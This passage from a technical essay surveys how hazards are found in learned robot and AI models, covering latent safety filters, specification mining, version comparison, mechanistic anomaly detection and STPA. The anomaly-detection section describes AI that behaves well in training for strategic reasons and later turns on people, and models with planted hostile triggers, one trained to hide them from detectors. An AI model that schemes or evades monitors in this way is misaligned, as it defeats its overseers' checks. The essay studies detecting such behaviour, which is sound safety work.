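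In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. "Rice has spilled" is easy to see in a colour image, so this hazard passes the union test. But spills are hard to predict, because full and empty bottles look the same until rice comes out. For more than half of the actions that caused a spill, the colour-only model had given a failure probability below 20%. An exact probabilistic bisimulation rules out this error, but a learned model can merge states that behave differently, and its forecast can then be wrong even when the failure is labelled correctly.

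Kim and colleagues tried to compensate for this with a stricter threshold, chosen so that the filter would miss about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, the arm spilled rice in 7 of 50 runs with each of two filters, one whose model used only colour images and one whose model also used a touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the colour-only filter allowed pouring in 9 of 50 runs and the other filter in 30. A filter that treats every possibly hazardous state as hazardous also blocks harmless actions.

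For the wax, they trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its encoding of the colour images contained no more information about the temperature than before (0.15 on the same scale). It also acted earlier than the filter with an infrared camera, and at more varied temperatures. The model seems to have learned from the extra training that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how to estimate the wax's temperature. This remedy works only if someone thinks of temperature before training.

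### Labelling latent states afterwards

A person or a language model could inspect the latent states afterwards and label any hazard they recognise, provided the hazard passes the union test. The models of Delgrange and colleagues include a decoder that describes a typical concrete state for each abstract one, which a person could look at. But if an abstract state contains both camera settings, the decoder gives one description for both, and any label applies to both.

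*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) states a theorem about filters that use only the latent state and the proposed action. Such a filter must make the same decision for all concrete states with the same latent state. If the action is safe in one of them and hazardous in another, the decision is wrong for at least one. A better classifier doesn't change this, because it receives the same input in both cases. A second encoder applied to the original sensor readings can recover information the first one dropped, but not information the sensors didn't record.

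They tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid walls and a block that appeared in different places. The camera images always showed the block. To test whether each filter could use the block's position, they made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. They set every filter to accept about 2% of all hazardous actions.

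| Design | Scene pairs told apart | Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to a finished world model | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Safety labels included in the world model's training | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first row shows the late labelling that the objection proposes. The images given to the encoder showed the block's position, but almost none of that information remained in the latent state. The latent states of the two scenes in a pair differed by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes. A more sensitive classifier might in principle use this difference, but dividing the latent space into a finite number of states would erase it unless a boundary happened to fall between the two latent states.

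Mootz and colleagues also measured how many safe actions such a division would block. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and calculated the share of safe actions in cells that also contained a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and allows no recorded hazard must block at least this share. The share was 96–97% for the finished world model and 44–46% for the separate encoder. These figures depend on cell size, and fell to 84–86% and 37% with twice as many groups of latent states.

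Even including the safety labels in training barely helped (second row of the table), perhaps because they were only one of several training goals. Copying a label into a reserved bit, as Delgrange and colleagues do, is more reliable. The comparison covers only one environment and one world model, and each of the first two designs was trained only once.

The separate encoder is a form of late refinement because anyone who still has the images can train one for a new hazard. With its filter, the ball reached 72% of the goals that the block did not cut off, the same share as without any filter. With the other two designs' filters, it reached 39% and 32%.

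Such an encoder needs labelled images, and language models could help to supply them. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models that accept both images and text on 250 images of constraint violations and 250 without any. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 75.8% of the images correctly but detected only 56.4% of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the violations but raised false alarms on 64.4% of the images without any. Newer models may well do better. Any such model needs the original images, though, so an engineer who wants to use one later has to store the recordings, which makes the privacy problem worse if the robot films people.

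## Finding hazards that nobody has named

Somebody has to notice a hazard before anyone can state it, by looking at what the robot does and realising that it matters. Stating the hazard then means identifying the states or runs in which it occurs, and the union test shows whether a model can express it. For example, anyone who labels images of the robot filming people must already know that filming is a problem.

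People have to make that judgement, but a finished model can show them states too rare to appear in any recording, provided it includes every step the robot can take. An engineer can read through 12 states in a few minutes and ask whether anybody would object to each one. The learned model of LunarLander has 16,384 states, so the engineer would need some way to pick out the behaviour worth looking at.

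### Mining formulas from recorded behaviour

Specification mining produces candidate properties from recorded runs. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, survey methods that produce LTL formulas. In the standard version, a user supplies a list of labels and two groups of runs, good and bad. The program looks for the shortest formula that is true of every good run and false of every bad one. If the formula didn't have to be short, it could list the differences between the recorded runs without revealing any general pattern.

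An algorithm that Neider and Gavran published in 2018 searches for a formula one size at a time, starting from 1, where size is the number of distinct parts in the formula. For example, □¬close has size 3 because its parts are close, ¬close and the whole formula. For each size, the algorithm writes a logic puzzle that has a solution exactly when some formula of that size separates the two groups. Some of the puzzle's variables determine which symbol goes where in the formula, and others record whether each part is true at each step of each run. A standard solver either finds a solution, which gives the formula, or proves that none exists, in which case the algorithm moves on to the next size.

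Nobody can sort runs into good and bad for a hazard that hasn't been identified. When all the runs are in one group, the shortest formula that fits them is "true", which fits any run. One method in the survey therefore looks for the most specific formula up to a given size, meaning that no stricter formula within that size also fits the runs. It proposes a formula, generates an artificial bad run to push the search towards a stricter one, and repeats this until no stricter formula fits.

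An engineer can also supply a template with gaps, such as □(? → ?), which means "whenever the first is true, so is the second". Suppose the engineer chooses four labels for the gaps: "close", "delivered", "loaded" and "nearby" (a person is nearby). There are 12 ways to fill the gaps with two different labels, and a single recorded trip rules out 10 of them.

| Step | Situation | True labels | Newly ruled out |
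|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor, loaded, nobody nearby | loaded | loaded → close, loaded → delivered, loaded → nearby |
| 2 | Junction, loaded, person nearby | loaded, nearby, close | close → delivered, nearby → delivered |
| 3 | Dock, loaded, nobody nearby | loaded | None |
| 4 | Dock, unloaded, nobody nearby | delivered | delivered → loaded, delivered → close, delivered → nearby |
| 5 | Dock, unloaded, person nearby | delivered, nearby | nearby → close, nearby → loaded |

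One of the two remaining formulas, □(close → nearby), is true by the definition of "close". The other, □(close → loaded), means that whenever the robot is close to a person, it is carrying a load.

One trip with one encounter is weak evidence for the formula, but the engineer can check it on the 12-state model. "Close" is true in two of those states, one with a load and one without, and the formula means that the robot never enters the one without. If the model checker finds no path to that state, the formula holds for every run of the robot, not just the recorded one.

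If the check succeeds, it may be because an empty robot waits at the dock until the junction is clear, but a loaded one drives up to people because training rewarded fast deliveries. Nobody had listed "takes more risks around people when it has a parcel" as a hazard. However, the formula would also be true if staff walk up to loaded robots to look for their parcels. Somebody has to watch the robot to find out which explanation is right.

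People may also misjudge the formulas they are shown. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a formula guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. When a formula allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right, because they tended to approve any formula. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

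Mined formulas should be easier to judge than the formulas in the experiment, which had 17 to 49 symbols. The engineer also only has to read them, not write them. Siu and colleagues report that the participants in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who knew some LTL, made many mistakes when translating English into LTL but did well when translating LTL into English. The tendency to approve is still a concern, because a mined formula accurately describes what the robot did, and people may take that accuracy as a sign that the behavior is safe.

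### Comparing two versions of an agent

When a developer retrains an agent, the old and new versions provide two groups of runs, and nobody has to judge which runs are good. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, PriTL, that finds formulas separating two groups of Markov chains. PriTL searches LTL formulas in order of size and uses PRISM to compute each formula's probability in every chain. If the lowest probability in one group exceeds the highest in the other by more than a set tolerance, PriTL reports the formula with a threshold halfway between the two. It also tries combining formulas with "and" and "or".

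In one test, Roy and colleagues trained ten policies to cross a slippery frozen lake to a campsite while avoiding holes in the ice, and ten only to reach the campsite. In under two seconds, PriTL found that the first group stayed out of holes with probability above 0.76 and the second did not. PriTL also compared two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets between two parties. It found that one party was more likely to learn the other's secrets first under one version than under the other. With more secrets to exchange, it found no difference. The search covers every formula within its limits on size and nesting, so in that case no single formula within those limits separates the two versions by more than the tolerance.

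That tolerance was 0.05, which is too large for many safety questions. If retraining raised the delivery robot's chance of a close encounter from 0.002 to 0.02 per trip, the risk would be ten times as high, but the difference of 0.018 would go unreported. An engineer could lower the tolerance, but the results would then include a larger number of trivial differences.

Engineers already compare ordinary software in a similar way. In *A Multi-level Methodology for Behavioral Comparison of Software-Intensive Systems*, Hendriks, van der Meer and Oortwijn (2022) worked with ASML, a maker of chip-production machines. Two engineers had moved a component to new technology and expected it to behave as before. The researchers learned 46 state machines, with 1,330 states in total, from logs of both versions. Their tool first showed that one of three test sets differed, then that six of the component's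 11 functions differed, and finally which steps were missing. One function had made 30 calls to a logging routine in the old version and made none in the new one. The engineers confirmed that they had not yet connected the new version to the logging system. After the researchers removed the logging calls from the old models, no differences remained.

The last stage of that comparison matches the states of the two machines by scoring every pair on how similar their surrounding transitions are. An engineer who maps two versions of the robot to the same 12 abstract states can skip this step and compare the transition probabilities directly. However, the comparison can find differences only in what the models record. The ASML models contained the order of function calls but not the values passed to the functions, so Hendriks and colleagues warn that some differences would be invisible. If the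 robot's model records "drive" but not the speed, a version that drives twice as fast may look the same.

Researchers also compare language models, which have no short list of states. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to two models and had a third model describe and group the differences between the answers. Comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way revealed undocumented changes. For example, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. But neither of their two methods detected that another model had been trained to assume its user is a woman, because the assumption never showed in its answers to those prompts.

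Looking inside the models might help with such cases. Jiralerspong and Bricken searched for internal features that one model has and another lacks, without specifying what to look for (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026). They found a feature in one of Alibaba's Qwen models that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. On artificial data with known differences, their method found more of the real differences than earlier methods but usually also produced more false alarms. They think finding more differences justifies the extra false alarms in safety audits, which seems right as long as someone has time to review the results.

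No comparison can reveal a hazard that both versions share. If the old robot filmed people too, the filming is not a difference.

### Behaviour produced for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). In his example, an AI system predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it would produce the same picture if it predicted that a thief would swap the diamond for a fake.

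Christiano's plan is to collect cases in which the diamond really stayed, and find an explanation of how the network's computations produce the predicted picture. For each new case, a detector then tests whether the same explanation applies. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but this method looks for unusual processing, even of inputs that look normal. It doesn't need a description of the feared harm, so ARC hopes it could catch an AI that behaves well during training for strategic reasons and then turns on people, even if nobody predicted how.

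The 12-state model can't do this, because it describes the robot's actions and not the reasons for them. In 2022, ARC lacked an adequate definition of an "explanation", which makes the task difficult. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a detector may not need to describe what each mechanism does, but notes that current methods identify active features rather than active mechanisms.

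Researchers have therefore tested simpler detectors on behaviour they planted themselves. They usually score a detector by the chance that it ranks a random anomaly above a random normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned others. They trained the detectors on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard questions with either set of names. Average scores were between 0.86 and 0.97 on arithmetic tasks but about 0.5 on judging the sentiment of a text, and no detector worked well for every model and task.

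*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much better results from a different approach. The method makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how each change affects the network's loss, a measure of error, on different inputs. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, their losses tend to rise and fall together. The detector flags an input whose loss doesn't move with the losses on a set of trusted examples. One test model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography suggested a software engineer. The detector scored 0.982 on this model, compared with 0.761 for the best alternative. It also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its planted behaviour from detectors that read internal activations.

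These results are impressive, but the experiments used planted anomalies and trusted examples that were known to be clean. Keenan and colleagues point out that users must trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs. If the robot has slowed down near staff ever since training, but only because they can report it, its trusted trips will probably include that behaviour, and the detector will treat it as normal.

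Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose that 100 of the robot's 100,000 decisions are anomalous, and that the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It then raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 54 is correct.

### Hazard analysis without recordings

Safety engineers have long looked for hazards by reasoning about how people will use a system. One structured method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. A team first lists the losses that people want to avoid, such as injury or loss of privacy, and the system conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For each command in the diagram, the team considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the robot's "drive"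 command, these might be:

- **Not given when needed:** the robot stays parked in a fire exit during an alarm.
- **Given when unsafe:** the robot drives while a person is in its path.
- **Given at the wrong time:** the robot sets off before the person unloading it has stepped back.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** the robot halts halfway through a lift door.

Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen, for example through a sensor fault or a flaw in the policy.

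STPA can find hazards that mining misses, such as the one at the fire exit. A parked robot isn't unusual, and if nobody has recorded a fire alarm, mining can't connect the two. The 12-state model can't express the hazard either, because it includes neither exits nor alarms. STPA is therefore most useful before the engineer builds the abstraction, when it can still influence which facts to keep. A team that listed privacy as a possible loss would probably have asked about the camera. Specification-first approaches such as Guaranteed Safe AI also need this analysis, because somebody has to decide which harms to rule out.

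Even a careful team will miss some hazards. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to recognise an unusual vehicle. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are safe and whether developers know about them. Developers can't show that the group of unknown unsafe scenarios is empty, so they try to shrink it through analysis, simulation and road tests, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

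### Typical behaviour and acceptable behaviour

The main objection to mining, comparison and anomaly detection is that they show what an agent does, or what has changed, but not what is acceptable. A mined rule such as □(close → loaded), which means that "loaded" is true whenever "close" is, could indicate a reckless robot or helpful staff. An anomaly could be a thief's trick or a sensible response to a situation that never arose in training.

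However, these methods reduce the number of things people have to judge. Mining left the robot's engineer with one formula to consider instead of 12, and the ASML engineers had to examine one missing routine instead of 1,330 states. This reduction matters because human verdicts are costly to obtain, although they can apply to any task and come closest to what people want, as *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot policies, notes. Differences may also be easier to judge than complete behaviour. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) cites social science work arguing that people find contrasting examples easier to explain because they only need to understand how two cases differ.

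This reply is convincing for hazards that show up as a change or an exception, but weaker for typical behaviour that is unacceptable. If a robot has filmed everyone it passed since its first day, an anomaly detector won't flag the filming, and comparing versions won't reveal it. Mining could produce the rule "whenever a person is nearby, the robot is recording", but only if "recording" is one of the labels. Somebody would still have to object to this rule rather than approve it as normal operation.

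None of these three methods can find a hazard in a feature that nobody recorded. Suppose the robot measures distances with ultrasound, which people can't hear but dogs can, and the sound distresses a visitor's guide dog. If the recordings contain neither the sound nor the dog's reaction, there is no label to mine and no difference to compare. The policy network has no input that depends on the dog, so its internal processing is normal. An STPA team might think of the dog, or the visitor might complain. The engineer would then have to start recording the sound and the dogs before any model could show how often this happens.
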